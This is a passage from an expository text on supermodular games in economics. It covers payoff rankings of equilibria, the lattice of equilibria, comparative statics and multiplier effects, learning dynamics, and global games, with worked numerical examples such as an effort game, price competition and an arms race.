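| Change to each player's payoff | Payoff at (2,2) | Payoff at (3,3) | Payoff at (4,4) | Payoff at (5,5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6.5 | 10 | 13.5 |
| Lose 6 per unit of partner's effort | −8 | −11.5 | −14 | −16.5 |
| Lose 3 if partner plays exactly 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 10 | 13.5 |
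| Subtract best payoff against partner's effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the third row, the middle equilibrium is the worst of the three. In the last row, the players are indifferent between the equilibria, and (5,5), which used to be better than all of them, is now worse.

Best replies can show that a player gets the same payoff in two equilibria only if the other players do the same thing in both. Her two equilibrium strategies are then best replies to the same behavior, so they give her the same payoff.

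### Equilibria that aren't comparable

Even when all externalities are positive, Theorem 7 compares two equilibria only if one is at least as high as the other for every player. Neary (2026), in *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games*, gives an example with six players on a network. Player 2's neighbours are players 3, 4 and 6. Player 4's other neighbour is player 5, and player 6's other neighbour is player 1. Each player plays the original game, without the bonus, with each of her neighbours and has to use the same strategy with all of them.

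A player wants to play b only if more than 60% of her neighbours do. Players 1, 3 and 5 have one neighbour each, so they copy that neighbour. Players 4 and 6 play b only if both their neighbours do, and player 2 plays b if at least two of her three neighbours do.

The game has four pure equilibria. Everyone plays a in the lowest and b in the highest. Only players 2, 3, 4 and 5 play b in the third equilibrium, and only players 1, 2, 3 and 6 do in the fourth. Neither of these last two is higher than the other, because players 4 and 5 play b only in the third and players 1 and 6 play b only in the fourth.

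To make the externalities positive, suppose each player also gets 1 for every neighbour who plays b. The payoffs are then:

| Players who play b | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Player 5 | Player 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 6 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| All six | 1.4 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

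For example, player 6 gets 1.6 in the second row, which is 0.6 from matching player 1 on a plus a bonus of 1 because player 2 plays b.

As Theorem 7 implies, every player does at least as well in the bottom row as in any other, and at least as badly in the top row. But the players disagree about the two middle rows. Players 4 and 5 prefer the equilibrium in which they play b, players 1 and 6 prefer the other, and players 2 and 3 are indifferent.

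Players can agree on which of two equilibria is better even when the equilibria aren't comparable. Suppose everyone except player 5 gets an extra 2 whenever player 5 plays b. This doesn't change anyone's best replies, but all six players now prefer the equilibrium in which 2, 3, 4 and 5 play b. Theorem 7 doesn't imply this agreement, so the analyst has to calculate the payoffs to find it.

Without any bonuses, the network also has no equilibrium that is worst for everyone. Player 4 does worst in the equilibrium where players 1, 2, 3 and 6 play b, and player 6 does worst in the one where players 2, 3, 4 and 5 do. The equilibrium in which nobody plays b is still best for every player, although player 1 does equally well in one other equilibrium.

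The effort game avoids this problem because all its equilibria are symmetric. Even without symmetry, any two equilibria are comparable in a two-player game where each player chooses a single number and always has only one best reply. If player 1 chooses a higher number in one equilibrium than in another, player 2's choice must be at least as high too, because with strategic complements her best reply never falls when his number rises. Equilibria that aren't comparable therefore require more than two players, strategies with several parts, or ties between best replies.

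### The lattice of equilibria

Some equilibria aren't comparable, but they still have bounds that are themselves equilibria. Zhou (1994), in *The set of Nash equilibria of a supermodular game is a complete lattice*, extended earlier work by Vives and showed that any collection of equilibria has a highest equilibrium at or below all of them and a lowest equilibrium at or above all of them. For the two middle equilibria in the network, these are the equilibrium in which nobody plays b and the one in which everyone plays b, respectively.

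The analyst can't always find these equilibria by taking the lower or higher of each player's strategies in two other equilibria. In the network, players 2 and 3 are the only ones who play b in both middle equilibria, so taking the lower strategies gives a profile in which only those two play b. This isn't an equilibrium, because only one of player 2's three neighbours plays b and she would rather switch to a.

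In the process Neary calls "contagion down", players start from this profile and can switch down, but not up, until nobody wants to switch down. Player 2 switches to a and player 3 follows, which leaves nobody playing b.

A player who plays a in the starting profile also plays a in at least one of the two original equilibria, where the others' actions are at least as high. She doesn't want to switch to b there, so she doesn't want to in the starting profile either. Each downward switch by the others makes b less attractive, so no one playing a ever wants to switch up. The process therefore ends at an equilibrium once no one playing b wants to switch down.

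The process also never moves below an equilibrium that lies below both of the original ones. The players who use b in such an equilibrium all start with b. None of them will be the first to switch, because b remains her best reply as long as the rest of this group plays b. The process therefore stops at the highest equilibrium below both.

To find the lowest equilibrium above both, the analyst starts from the higher of the two strategies each player uses in them and lets players switch only upwards. In the network, everyone plays b in this starting profile, which is already an equilibrium. Neary proves these results for games with two strategies per player and unique best replies. They also hold with more strategies if best replies remain unique and each player's strategies can be ranked from lowest to highest.

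Because the equilibria form a lattice, any two of them have an equilibrium above both and one below both. With positive externalities, every player likes the upper one at least as much as either of the two, and no player prefers the lower one to either. In the network, players 1 and 6 disagree with players 4 and 5 about the middle equilibria, but all four like everyone playing b at least as much as any of those equilibria.

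With two players, the extra switching isn't necessary. Echenique (2003), in *The equilibrium set of two-player games with complementarities is a sublattice*, proved that if each player's strategies can be ranked from lowest to highest, then taking each player's lower strategy from any two equilibria also gives an equilibrium, and so does taking each player's higher strategy. This matters when there are ties. Suppose two people can each contribute to a project at no cost, and each gets 1 if the other contributes. Neither person's choice affects her own payoff, so all four profiles are equilibria. The two in which only one person contributes aren't comparable, and each person prefers the one in which the other contributes. Taking the lower strategies from these two gives the equilibrium in which neither contributes, and taking the higher strategies gives the one in which both do.

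Zhou's proof had a gap, which Yu (2024) found and repaired in *Existence and structure of Nash equilibria for supermodular games*. The proof assumed that a compact set of strategies is always closed, which is true for sets of real numbers but not for every lattice. Yu's counterexample has a lowest strategy, a highest strategy, and infinitely many in between, none of which ranks above another. The gap doesn't affect finite games such as the network. Yu's version also allows one player's choices to limit another's options.

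Under weaker conditions than these, a game may have no lowest equilibrium. Yu (2024), in *Nash equilibria of games with generalized complementarities*, gives a payoff function that we can read as the profit of a firm choosing quality and advertising, each 0 or 1. The firm earns 0 if both are 0, and 1 otherwise. Its best choices are (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), which have a highest member but no lowest one. If the firm is the only player, these are also the equilibria. The payoff function meets one of the weaker conditions Yu studies, but it isn't quasi-supermodular, because advertising adds to profit when quality is 0 but not when quality is 1.

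### When players fail to coordinate

The ranking compares equilibria, but players may not reach one. Milgrom and Roberts point out that when strangers play a game without precedent, there is little reason to suppose they predict one another correctly. Their strategies may still be rationalizable, but their payoffs can be worse than in any equilibrium.

In the effort game, a player who chooses an effort of 4 when her partner chooses 2 gets a payoff of only 2, less than the 4 she would get in the worst equilibrium. Her partner benefits from the mismatch, getting a payoff of 8.

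She can avoid this risk by choosing 2, her strategy in the lowest equilibrium. This earns her at least 4 if her partner chooses at least 2, but only 2 if he chooses 1 and 0 if he chooses 0.

With negative externalities, the player who does less is at risk. In the one-period arms race, a country that buys nothing while its opponent buys 2 units gets a payoff of −9, which is worse than the −7 each country gets in the worst equilibrium, where both buy 2. The safe choice is now the strategy from the highest equilibrium, because a country that buys 2 gets at least −7 whatever its opponent does.

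In other games, nobody gains from a mismatch. In the simple version of Bryant's model, where output depends on the smaller effort, a player who chooses 2 while her partner chooses 0 loses 2, and her partner gets 0, as each would in the worst equilibrium. In the game with strategies a and b, before we add the bonus, both players get nothing if their choices differ, which is worse for both than any of the three equilibria.

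### People outside the game

The payoff ranking covers only the players, and people outside the game may rank the equilibria differently. In price competition, firms prefer the equilibrium with the highest prices, but their customers prefer the one with the lowest.

Suppose two firms have no production costs and charge whole-dollar prices from $2 to $5. Between them they serve 700 customers, who each buy one unit. A firm sells 350 units if the prices are equal, and gains or loses 100 sales for every dollar by which its price is below or above its rival's. There are two equilibria:

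| Price at both firms | Profit of each firm | Total paid by customers |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | $1,050 | $2,100 |
| $4 | $1,400 | $2,800 |

When both charge $3, a firm that raises its price to $4 earns only $1,000. When both charge $4, a firm that cuts its price to $3 earns $1,350. So neither firm wants to change its price alone, although both earn more when both charge $4.

Raising the price from $3 to $4 gives the firms another $700 in total, all of it from customers. If the higher price also led some customers to stop buying, customers would lose more than the firms gained, because some goods worth more to customers than they cost to supply would go unsold.

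As in the earlier Cournot example, this game has several equilibria only because the firms must choose whole numbers. If they could charge any price, both would charge $3.50. With linear, logit or constant-elasticity-of-substitution demand, there is only one equilibrium, and so nothing to rank, unless some other feature, such as whole-dollar pricing, creates more.

Other games can affect outsiders too. Countries in the one-period arms race prefer the lowest equilibrium, which has no arms, but their suppliers sell 14 worth of arms in the highest. Vives and Vravosinos cite a 2019 result by Rota-Graziosi that coordinating taxes can make every player better off in a tax competition game with positive externalities. The players are governments, so whether taxpayers gain depends on how much the governments' payoffs reflect taxpayers' interests.

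### Checking a claimed ranking

To check a claim that one equilibrium is better than another:

1. Find out what the players' payoffs are. Their best replies aren't enough.
2. Check the externalities for each player separately. With increasing differences, a player prefers higher equilibria if her payoff from her lowest strategy never falls as the others do more. She prefers lower equilibria if her payoff from her highest strategy never rises.
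3. If a player passes neither test, calculate her payoff in each equilibrium, including the mixed ones.
4. Check that one equilibrium is at least as high as the other for every player. If not, compare their payoffs directly.
5. If the players might fail to coordinate, calculate what each would get from a mismatch.
6. List the people whom the outcome affects but who aren't players, and work out their gains and losses separately.

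## Predicting how the equilibria move when conditions change

Analysts often want to know how equilibria move when a tax, a technology or some other condition outside the game changes. They represent the condition by a parameter t, which the players take as given. In a game with strategic complements, if a rise in t makes higher strategies more attractive to the players, neither the lowest nor the highest equilibrium can fall.

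### The theorem and its proof

Milgrom and Roberts prove this as their Theorem 6. It covers a family of supermodular games that differ only in a parameter t, with the added condition that no player's gain from switching to a higher strategy falls when t rises and the others' strategies stay fixed. This is increasing differences again, with t in place of the other players' strategies. For a smooth payoff f, it means ∂²f/∂x∂t ≥ 0 for every component x of the player's own strategy.

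Let b(x, t) be the profile of the players' lowest best replies to a profile x. By Topkis's theorem, b(x, t) does not fall when t rises. Let D(t) be the set of profiles x for which b(x, t) ≤ x. By Tarski's theorem, the lowest member of D(t) is the lowest equilibrium.

Now let t′ be higher than t. If x belongs to D(t′), then

b(x, t) ≤ b(x, t′) ≤ x,

so x also belongs to D(t). Raising the parameter can therefore remove profiles from this set but can't add any. The lowest member of the smaller set is at least as high as the lowest member of the larger one, so the lowest equilibrium does not fall. A mirror-image argument with highest best replies covers the highest equilibrium.

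The lowest and highest equilibria also bound mixed equilibria, correlated equilibria and rationalizable play, so those bounds rise too. Milgrom and Roberts credit Lippman, Mamer and McCardle with a 1987 theorem that one can choose an equilibrium at each value of the parameter so that the chosen equilibrium rises with the parameter. Theorem 6 identifies two such choices, the lowest equilibrium and the highest.

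### A higher return in the effort game

In the effort game, suppose the return on a unit of effort by itself rises from 1 to 1.6, so that a player's payoff is

own effort × (1.6 + partner's effort) − cost of own effort.

Every extra unit of effort now earns 0.6 more than before, whatever the partner does, so the condition holds. The best replies change as follows:

| Partner's effort | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
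|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply when the return is 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Best reply when the return is 1.6 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The equilibria are now (4,4) and (5,5). The lowest has risen from 2 to 4 and the highest from 4 to 5. The set D had six members when the return was 1 and now contains only these two profiles.

Partners who were at (2,2) now climb through (3,3) to (4,4), because the best reply to 2 is now 3 and the best reply to 3 is 4. They also reach (4,4) if they move one at a time, whoever moves first. One partner goes to 3, the other goes straight to 4, and the first then goes to 4 as well. Neary proves that when players have unique best replies and revise only upwards, they end at the same profile in whatever order they revise.

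Partners who were already at (4,4) stay there, because a fifth unit of effort costs 6.5 and earns only 5.6 against a partner who plays 4. The highest equilibrium has risen to (5,5), but this process does not take them to it. More generally, as Vives and Vravosinos explain, players who start from any old equilibrium and keep replying to one another reach a new equilibrium that is at least as high, but not necessarily the new highest one.

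The size of the movement depends on where the return starts:

| Return on a unit of effort by itself | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | (0,0), (1,1), (2,2) |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | (2,2), (3,3), (4,4) |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | (4,4), (5,5) |
| Above 2.5 | (5,5) |

At a return on the boundary between two rows, the equilibria of both rows exist. Raising the return from 1 to 1.4 changes nothing, while raising it from 1.4 to 1.6 moves the lowest equilibrium by two units. Lowering the return again may not reverse the move. If the return goes back to 1 after the partners have climbed to (4,4), they stay there, because (4,4) is also an equilibrium at that return.

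The parameter can also be a list, such as a separate return for each partner. Suppose only the first partner's return rises to 1.6. From (2,2), she moves to 3, the second partner follows to 3, she moves to 4, and he follows again. The lowest and highest equilibria are now both (4,4), so raising one partner's return has removed every other equilibrium.

### Costs and prices

Theorem 6 also applies to games that become supermodular when payoffs are replaced by their logarithms, provided that the transformed payoffs satisfy the condition on the parameter. In price competition, a firm's unit cost c enters its log profit only through the term log(p − c). The cross derivative of this term with respect to price and cost is 1/(p − c)², which is positive, so higher costs mean higher prices in both extreme equilibria.

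The two logit firms from earlier both charge 3 when their unit cost is 1. If both costs rise to 2, both prices rise to 4. If only the first firm's cost rises to 2, its price rises to about 3.72, and the second firm raises its price to about 3.39 although its own cost is still 1.

### A middle equilibrium can fall

Theorem 6 makes no promise about the equilibria in between. Suppose two players each choose an action from 0 to 1, and a player who chooses x when the other chooses y gets

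x(t + 3y² − 2y³) − x²/2.

Her best reply is t + 3y² − 2y³, or 1 if that is larger than 1. It rises with y and with t. A small increase in t moves the equilibria as follows:

| | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| t = 0.02 | 0.021 | 0.46 | 1 |

The lowest equilibrium rises, and the highest stays at the upper limit. But the middle one falls, even though both players now find higher actions more attractive.

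The middle equilibrium falls when t rises because the slope of the best reply there is 1.5, which is more than 1. After t rises, the best reply to 0.5 is 0.52, so 0.5 is no longer an equilibrium. Lowering the action by 0.04, to 0.46, lowers the best reply by about 0.06, also to 0.46, so 0.46 is the new equilibrium.

When t rises to 0.02, the middle equilibrium falls, but players who start at 0.5 and keep replying to each other raise their actions to 0.52, 0.55, 0.59, 0.66, 0.75, 0.87, 0.97 and then 1. If they start at 0.45, their actions fall towards 0.021. The middle equilibrium is therefore a threshold between the starting points that lead up and those that lead down. Because it has fallen, more starting points now lead to the highest equilibrium.

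### The correspondence principle

This behaviour extends beyond the example. Suppose a rule picks one equilibrium for each value of t, and its choice varies continuously with t. Echenique (2002) proved in *Comparative Statics by Adaptive Dynamics and the Correspondence Principle* that if the choice does not rise with t, the rule must be picking unstable equilibria.

The argument is short when each player has one best reply. Suppose the equilibrium selected by the rule falls when t increases slightly. By continuity, the old equilibrium is close to the new one. But the increase in t raises the players' best replies, so players who start at the old equilibrium never go below it. They can't approach the new equilibrium, because it isn't at or above the old one. Players can therefore start as near to the new equilibrium as we like and still fail to reach it.

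Paul Samuelson had earlier used the same idea, assuming that an equilibrium is stable in order to predict how it moves, and called it the correspondence principle. Vives and Vravosinos describe Echenique's result as a version of this principle that covers many variables at once and changes of any size. The result is useful because it predicts that the stable equilibria between the lowest and highest also rise, and economists, as McLennan notes, generally reject equilibria that are clearly unstable.

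Echenique (2004), in *A weak correspondence principle for models with complementarities*, shows the converse under additional regularity conditions, namely that choices that rise with the parameter are stable. Kwong (2014), in *A correspondence principle for cooperative differential equations*, studies continuous-time adjustment in systems where a rise in one variable never slows the growth of another. There too, equilibria that attract every nearby starting point must move up with the parameter.

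Continuity matters because, without it, the selected actions can fall as t rises even if every selected equilibrium is stable. For example, players might be at the highest equilibrium when t is 0 and at the lowest when t is 0.02, perhaps because they have lost confidence in each other. Both equilibria are stable, but the players' actions fall from 1 to 0.021. An analyst who predicts that actions will rise is therefore also assuming that players don't switch equilibria for some unrelated reason.

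### Comparing whole sets of equilibria

According to *Weak Monotone Comparative Statics* (2023), the whole set of equilibria in such games rises in the weak set order, so every old equilibrium has a new one at or above it, and every new equilibrium has an old one at or below it. The strong set order would also require the lower of any old and new equilibrium to be an old equilibrium, and the higher to be a new one. The middle equilibria above break this rule because the new one, 0.46, is lower than the old one, 0.5, but was not an equilibrium when t was 0.

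The difference matters when interpreting data. Suppose an economist observes 100 pairs of partners playing the effort game. When the return on effort is 1, 90 pairs are at (4,4) and 10 are at (2,2), so average effort is 3.8. When the return is 1.4, 50 pairs are at each equilibrium, so average effort is 3. An economist who regressed effort on the return would estimate that a higher return reduces effort, even though the equilibria are the same at both returns.

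In *Testing Models With Multiple Equilibria by Quantile Methods*, Echenique and Komunjer (2009) avoid this problem by testing small and large quantiles, the values that only a small share of observations fall below or above. Because the extreme equilibria move in a known direction, the theory has implications for the two ends of the distribution even when it has none for the average. Their method applies to models in which the outcome varies continuously.

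### The multiplier

A rise in the parameter affects each player in two ways. It changes what she wants to do when the others' actions stay fixed, and it changes the others' actions, which she then responds to. With strategic complements, both effects move her action in the same direction. Cooper and John measure how much the second effect adds to the first.

Suppose payoffs are smooth, each of I players chooses one number, and they are at a stable symmetric equilibrium. Let ρ be the amount by which a player raises her action when all the others raise theirs by 1. If only one other player raises his action by 1, she raises hers by ρ/(I − 1). Suppose a shock would make one player raise her action by a small amount d if the others' actions stayed fixed. Let S be the total change in all players' actions after everyone has adjusted.

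Each player's change causes I − 1 others to respond, each by ρ/(I − 1) times as much, so it adds ρ times its own size to the total. Therefore

S = d + ρS, which gives S = d/(1 − ρ).

If ρ is 0.5, the total change is twice the direct effect. With two players and a direct effect of 1, the player who received the shock does 1.33 more and her partner does 0.67 more, for a total of 2. With 11 players, she does 1.05 more and each of the other ten does about 0.10 more, so the total is still 2.

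If the shock hits all players equally, each changes her action by d/(1 − ρ), as Vives shows for a game with many players. The change builds up in rounds of d, ρd, ρ²d and so on.

Cooper and John say that a game has multiplier effects if the total response to a shock exceeds the equilibrium response of the player who received it, and her equilibrium response exceeds her direct response. They prove that this happens exactly when the game has strategic complements. With substitutes, her equilibrium response still exceeds her direct response, but the total response is smaller than her equilibrium response. For example, if there are two players, ρ is −0.5 and her direct response is 1, she does 1.33 more in equilibrium, her partner does 0.67 less, and the total rises by only 0.67.

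The formula requires ρ to be less than 1, which is why Cooper and John restrict it to stable equilibria. At the middle equilibrium in the example above, ρ is 1.5, so the "multiplier" is 1/(1 − 1.5) = −2. Multiplying it by the 0.02 increase in t gives −0.04, which matches the equilibrium's fall from 0.5 to 0.46, but the players move away from this new equilibrium.

The multiplier also describes only small changes. As t rises further in that game, the lowest equilibrium and ρ both rise, with ρ approaching 1. When t reaches about 0.096, the lowest and middle equilibria meet at an action of 0.21. Just above that value, neither exists, so the lowest equilibrium jumps to 1. The effort game has a similar jump when the return on effort passes 1.5. An analyst who estimated the multiplier from small changes well before the jump would have no warning of it.

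### What happens to payoffs

Higher strategies don't always mean higher payoffs. Suppose that externalities are positive and that a rise in the parameter from t to t′ doesn't lower anyone's payoff while all strategies stay fixed. Let (z, Z) be an old equilibrium, where z is one player's strategy and Z the others', and let (y, Y) be a new equilibrium at least as high. Then

f(y, Y, t′) ≥ f(z, Y, t′) ≥ f(z, Z, t′) ≥ f(z, Z, t).

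The first two steps apply the proof of the payoff ranking to the game after the change. The third step uses the direct effect of the parameter. By Theorem 6, the worst and best equilibria both qualify, so every player's payoff rises or stays the same in each of them.

In the effort game, each partner's payoff in the lowest equilibrium rises from 4 to 12.4 when the return on effort rises from 1 to 1.6. The higher return on the 2 units of effort she already puts in adds 1.2, her partner's increase from 2 to 4 units adds 4, and her own increase to 4 units adds the remaining 3.2. The payoff in the highest equilibrium rises from 10 to 16.5.

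The condition on direct effects is needed because best replies depend only on differences between payoffs. Take the game with actions from 0 to 1 again, where t works as a reward for each unit of action. A penalty of t for each unit by which a player falls short of 1 gives her the same incentive. It subtracts t from her payoff at every profile compared with the reward, which doesn't affect her choice. The equilibria are the same under both, but the payoffs in the lowest equilibrium differ:

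| t | Action in the lowest equilibrium | Payoff with a reward | Payoff with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.021 | 0.0002 | −0.02 |
| 0.09 | 0.153 | 0.012 | −0.078 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A penalty of 0.09 raises the players' actions slightly but leaves both players worse off than with no penalty, because their actions are still far below 1 and the penalty applies to the whole shortfall. A penalty of 0.10 removes the low equilibrium, so neither player incurs a penalty and each gets a payoff of 0.5.

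A penalty can also lower the players' payoffs without changing what they do. In the effort game, a penalty of 0.6 for each unit of effort below 5 affects best replies in the same way as raising the return to 1.6. Partners at (4,4) stay there, and their payoffs fall from 10 to 9.4.

If a parameter change lowers payoffs directly, the analyst has to combine that loss with the effect of the players' changed actions. If both logit firms' unit costs rose from 1 to 2 and prices stayed the same, each firm's profit would fall from 1,000 to 500. In equilibrium, both firms raise their prices by 1, so customers pay all of the extra cost and each firm's profit returns to 1,000. If only the first firm's cost rises, its profit falls to about 719 and its rival's rises to about 1,390.

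With negative externalities, even a change that directly benefits the players can hurt them. In the one-period arms race, where each country buys 0, 1 or 2 units, suppose the cost of a unit falls from 3.5 to 2.9. When the countries have equal arms, one more unit brings a benefit of 3, so each country now wants to buy more than the other. In the only equilibrium, both buy 2 units and each country's payoff is −5.8. Before the price fell, the lowest equilibrium had no arms and a payoff of 0. Countries that were already buying 2 units each do gain, from −7 to −5.8.

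### Games with strategic substitutes

Without strategic complements, players' reactions to one another can counteract the direct effect of a parameter change. In a Cournot duopoly, a subsidy makes each firm want to produce more, but each also wants to produce less when its rival produces more.

Roy and Sabarwal (2010), in *Monotone Comparative Statics for Games With Strategic Substitutes*, give a test for whether the direct effect outweighs the indirect effect. At the higher parameter value, one finds the players' best replies to an old equilibrium, and then their best replies to those replies. If this second profile is at least as high as the old equilibrium, some new equilibrium is too.

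To see why, call the old equilibrium "low" and the first round of new best replies "high". Best replies now fall as the others do more, so the new replies to any profile between low and high are no higher than the replies to low, which are high. They are also no lower than the replies to high, which are at or above low by the test. So the best replies to any profile between low and high also lie between low and high. If strategies form intervals and best replies are continuous, some profile in that range must be a best reply to itself.

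Roy and Sabarwal apply this to two firms that divide a subsidy. For a numerical case, suppose the price is 12 minus total output and each firm's unit cost is 3, so that both produce 3 without a subsidy. The two subsidy rates add up to 3:

| Subsidy per unit, firm 1 | Subsidy per unit, firm 2 | Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1.8 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
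| 2.4 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

Both outputs rise in the first two rows. In the third, firm 2 produces less despite its subsidy, because firm 1 has expanded so much. Roy and Sabarwal show that both outputs rise or stay the same if and only if each firm's share of the subsidy is between one third and two thirds.

Reversing the order of firm 2's outputs makes this game supermodular, but Theorem 6 doesn't apply when both firms receive a subsidy. Firm 2's subsidy makes higher output more attractive, and higher output now counts as a lower strategy, so the theorem's condition fails. If only firm 1 is subsidised, the theorem does apply and implies that firm 1 produces more and firm 2 less, as in the last row.

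*Rationalizability, adaptive dynamics, and the correspondence principle in games with strategic substitutes* (2010) finds that, under natural conditions, equilibria that rise with the parameter are stable in these games too.

### Games with neither complements nor substitutes

In some games, a player wants to do more in response to the others in one situation and less in another. Suppose two contestants each choose an effort from 0 to 1, and a contestant's chance of winning a prize is

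own effort / (0.5 + total effort).

A contestant who is more than 0.5 ahead gains more from extra effort when her rival does slightly more. Otherwise she gains less.

*Comparative statics in strategic form games* (Escobar, 2024) handles such games by requiring a large enough change. At every level of her own action, a player's incentive to do more must be greater after the change than before it, even if the other players also do more after the change. Her reaction to the others then can't outweigh the direct effect of the change. The set of equilibria rises in the weak set order if payoffs are also continuous, each player's actions form an interval, and her payoff is quasiconcave in her own action.

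In the contest, the first bit of effort adds three times as much to a contestant's chance of winning when her rival makes no effort as when her rival makes an effort of 1. This is the worst case, so Escobar's condition holds if the prize more than triples for both contestants. But if the contestants value the prize equally and have the same constant cost per unit of effort, even a smaller increase in the prize raises their effort in a symmetric equilibrium, unless their effort is already at a limit. Escobar's result is more useful when the contestants differ and the analyst can't solve for the equilibria.

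In the duopoly, if each firm can produce at most 4 units, Escobar's condition for substitutes requires a subsidy of at least 1 per unit for each firm, because a rival that now produces 3 could add 1 more unit. Equal subsidies of any size pass Roy and Sabarwal's test, but the analyst has to know the old equilibrium and calculate two rounds of best replies. With strategic complements, the others' higher actions strengthen a player's incentive to do more, so Escobar's condition holds for any change, however small, that strengthens this incentive at every fixed profile.

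## Judging which equilibrium will be played

The payoff ranking identifies the equilibrium that players would prefer, but they may play a different one, as when partners get stuck at (2,2) in the effort game. To predict play, an analyst has to know more about the players, starting with how they learn from experience.

### Where learning can lead

Suppose the same players play a supermodular game repeatedly and adjust their strategies as they go. Milgrom and Roberts prove in Theorem 8 that, under a wide class of learning processes, their strategies end up between the lowest and highest equilibria.

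A process is adaptive if each player's choices eventually stay within the range of strategies that recent play can justify. More precisely, suppose we pick a date and note the lowest and highest strategies that each player has used since then. A player's strategy is justified if none of her other strategies does better against every profile of the others' strategies within those limits. The process is adaptive if, whichever date we pick, there is a later date after which each player's choices always lie between her lowest and highest justified strategies.

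This requires very little of the players. Suppose a firm's two rivals charged 2 and 5 in one round and 3 and 4 in another. The firm may respond to any price from 2 to 3 by the first rival and any price from 4 to 5 by the second, including combinations it has never seen. The class includes players who respond to the last round, players who treat the past frequencies of the others' choices as probabilities (which economists call fictitious play), and Bayesian learners. It excludes players who never give up a dominated strategy.

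The proof parallels the repeated deletion of dominated strategies. If play stays within certain limits from some date on, only strategies that survive the next round of deletion are justified, so the players' choices eventually stay within the narrower limits that this round produces. The same argument applies to the new limits, and repeating it shows that efforts in the effort game eventually stay between 2 and 4. If a game has only one equilibrium, every adaptive process converges to it.

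Learning is less reliable in other games. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can cycle forever, even with two players and a few strategies each. Theorem 8 doesn't rule out cycles, but it confines them. For example, if the partners in the effort game start at (2,4) and each replies to the other's last effort, they alternate between (2,4) and (4,2) forever. Each gets 8 and 2 in alternate rounds, an average of 5, which is better than the worst equilibrium and much worse than the best.

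Players who keep trying new strategies can leave the limits whenever they experiment. Milgrom and Roberts consider one such model and find that, in finite games, play almost surely ends up within the limits except when players experiment. The theorem gives no estimate of how long this takes. Like the bounds on rationalizable play, it excludes nothing when the lowest and highest profiles in the game are both equilibria.

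### Equilibria within reach

An analyst who knows where the players start can often say more. Neary studies players who revise one at a time, in any order, each switching to her best reply. To find the lowest equilibrium they can reach, let players make only downward moves until nobody wants to move down, and then only upward moves until nobody wants to move up. Reversing the two phases gives the highest. In the effort game, this produces:

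| Starting efforts | Lowest equilibrium within reach | Highest equilibrium within reach |
|---|---|---|
| (1,3) | (2,2) | (3,3) |
| (2,4) | (2,2) | (4,4) |
| (3,4) | (3,3) | (4,4) |
| (4,5) | (4,4) | (4,4) |

From (2,4), the outcome depends only on who moves first. If the partner at 2 moves first, she goes up to 4 and they stay at (4,4). If the partner at 4 moves first, he goes down to 2 and they stay at (2,2). They can't reach (3,3), although it lies between the other two.

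As players revise, the lowest equilibrium within reach can only rise and the highest can only fall. Suppose players 2, 4, 5 and 6 in the six-player network start with b and the other two with a. At first, all four equilibria lie between these limits. If player 1 revises first, she switches to b, and the only equilibrium still within reach is the one where everyone plays b. If player 6 revises first, he switches to a, and that equilibrium is no longer within reach. Neary's proofs for two actions again largely extend to games with more actions, such as the effort game.

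The limits still apply if several players revise at once, but play may then never settle, as in the cycle between (2,4) and (4,2). Olszewski (2021), in *On sequences of iterations of increasing and continuous mappings on complete lattices*, gives bounds on play when all players revise together. In one example, two players each choose an effort from 0 to 1, and each gets the smaller effort minus a fraction of her own. Every common effort is an equilibrium, so Theorem 8 excludes nothing. Each player's best reply is to match her partner, so players who start at 0.3 and 0.7 keep swapping those efforts. Olszewski's bounds for this start are 0.3 and 0.7.

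### Mixed equilibria are unstable

The analyst can usually set aside mixed equilibria, in which players randomise. Echenique and Edlin (2004) show in *Mixed equilibria are unstable in games of strategic complements* that these equilibria are unstable under a broad class of learning processes when complementarities are strict.

For example, in the effort game's mixed equilibrium with efforts of 2 and 3, each partner is indifferent between the two. If one partner thinks the other is slightly more likely to play 3 than 2, she strictly prefers 3. When she plays it, her partner has more reason to play 3 as well, and they move towards (3,3). If she instead thinks 2 is slightly more likely, they move towards (2,2) in the same way.

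A mixed equilibrium can be worse for everyone than any pure one, as in the game with strategies a and b and no bonus. Players who learn are unlikely to stay at a mixed equilibrium, although they may pass through outcomes that are just as bad.

Echenique (2003), in *Mixed equilibria in games of strategic complementarities*, shows that a game with strategic complements keeps that property when players can randomise, provided each strategy is a single number. One randomised strategy counts as higher than another if, for any cutoff, it is at least as likely to produce a choice above that cutoff. Under this ordering, all the equilibria, including mixed ones, form a complete lattice. The result fails when strategies have several parts.

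### Slight uncertainty about payoffs

So far, the players have known the payoffs exactly. In a global game, each player sees them with a small private error, which can leave only one equilibrium. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* traces the idea to Carlsson and van Damme (1993) and describes the mechanism as contagion. Players who see extreme payoffs have a dominant action, which affects what players with slightly less extreme information want to do, and so on.

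For an example, suppose the partners in the effort game can choose only 2 or 4, and let r be the return on a unit of effort by itself, which has been 1 until now. If a player thinks that her partner will choose 4 with probability q, her expected gain from choosing 4 instead of 2 is

2r − 4 + 4q.

So 4 is dominant if r is above 2, and 2 is dominant if r is below 0. In between, (2,2) and (4,4) are both equilibria if the partners know r.

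Now suppose r is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 3, and each partner sees it with an independent error of up to 0.05 in either direction. A player who sees more than 2 chooses 4. If a player sees exactly 2, her partner is as likely to have seen a higher number as a lower one, so he chooses 4 with a probability of at least 1/2. Her expected gain from choosing 4 is therefore at least 2, so she would still choose 4 if she saw a slightly lower number.

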